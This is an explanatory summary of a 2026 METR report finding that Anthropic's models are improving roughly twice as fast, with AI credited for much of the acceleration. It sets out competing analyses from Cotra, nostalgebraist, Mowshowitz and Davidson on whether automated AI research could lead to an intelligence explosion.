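METR concludes that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measurement is a combined benchmark score that has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and a version that includes all developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that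 AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

Outsiders can't check that last figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Ord had warned in 2025 that companies might improve their leading models this way without anyone outside knowing, and had recommended that they disclose their current capabilities. METR was still able to publish its overall conclusions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says the models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

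If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have multiplied research labour by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in steps. Growth in training compute did not speed up, so software has to account for the whole increase. If software normally contributes half of all progress, it has to improve three times as fast:

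0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

If software contributes two thirds of AI progress, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times. Labour is only one input to software research, and if experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, which raises the required increase to around 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra argues that if such gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

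A sceptical reading explains the acceleration without a tenfold increase in labour. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that has continued since that year, that progress at OpenAI also roughly doubled in speed when the company introduced reasoning models in 2024. Nobody credited AI agents with that speedup, because the agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's models show no such jump until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. In that case, much of the acceleration comes from running the loop at scale for the first time, which a company can do only once.

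METR had access to Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning and compute, so it could examine this explanation more closely than outsiders can. It does think that factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. More data may not settle the matter quickly, because a one-time benefit would leave progress at a steady, faster pace, and the same might happen if AI's growing help only just offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

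The report surprised many forecasters. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz puts the current pace several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027* and sees no clear bottleneck.

Tom Davidson, who helped develop the software-explosion models, is more cautious. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he considers early automation of AI research much more likely than he did before, but an explosion afterwards only moderately more likely. The pace of progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra research labour is almost useless on its own. But compute could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Researchers may also need to train on ever larger computers to find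 some algorithms, in which case progress would slow if the computers stopped growing.

METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific ones. *AI 2027* appears more convinced of an explosion than Davidson is. He says AI progress would become much faster once AI did all the research, even if progress never accelerated further.
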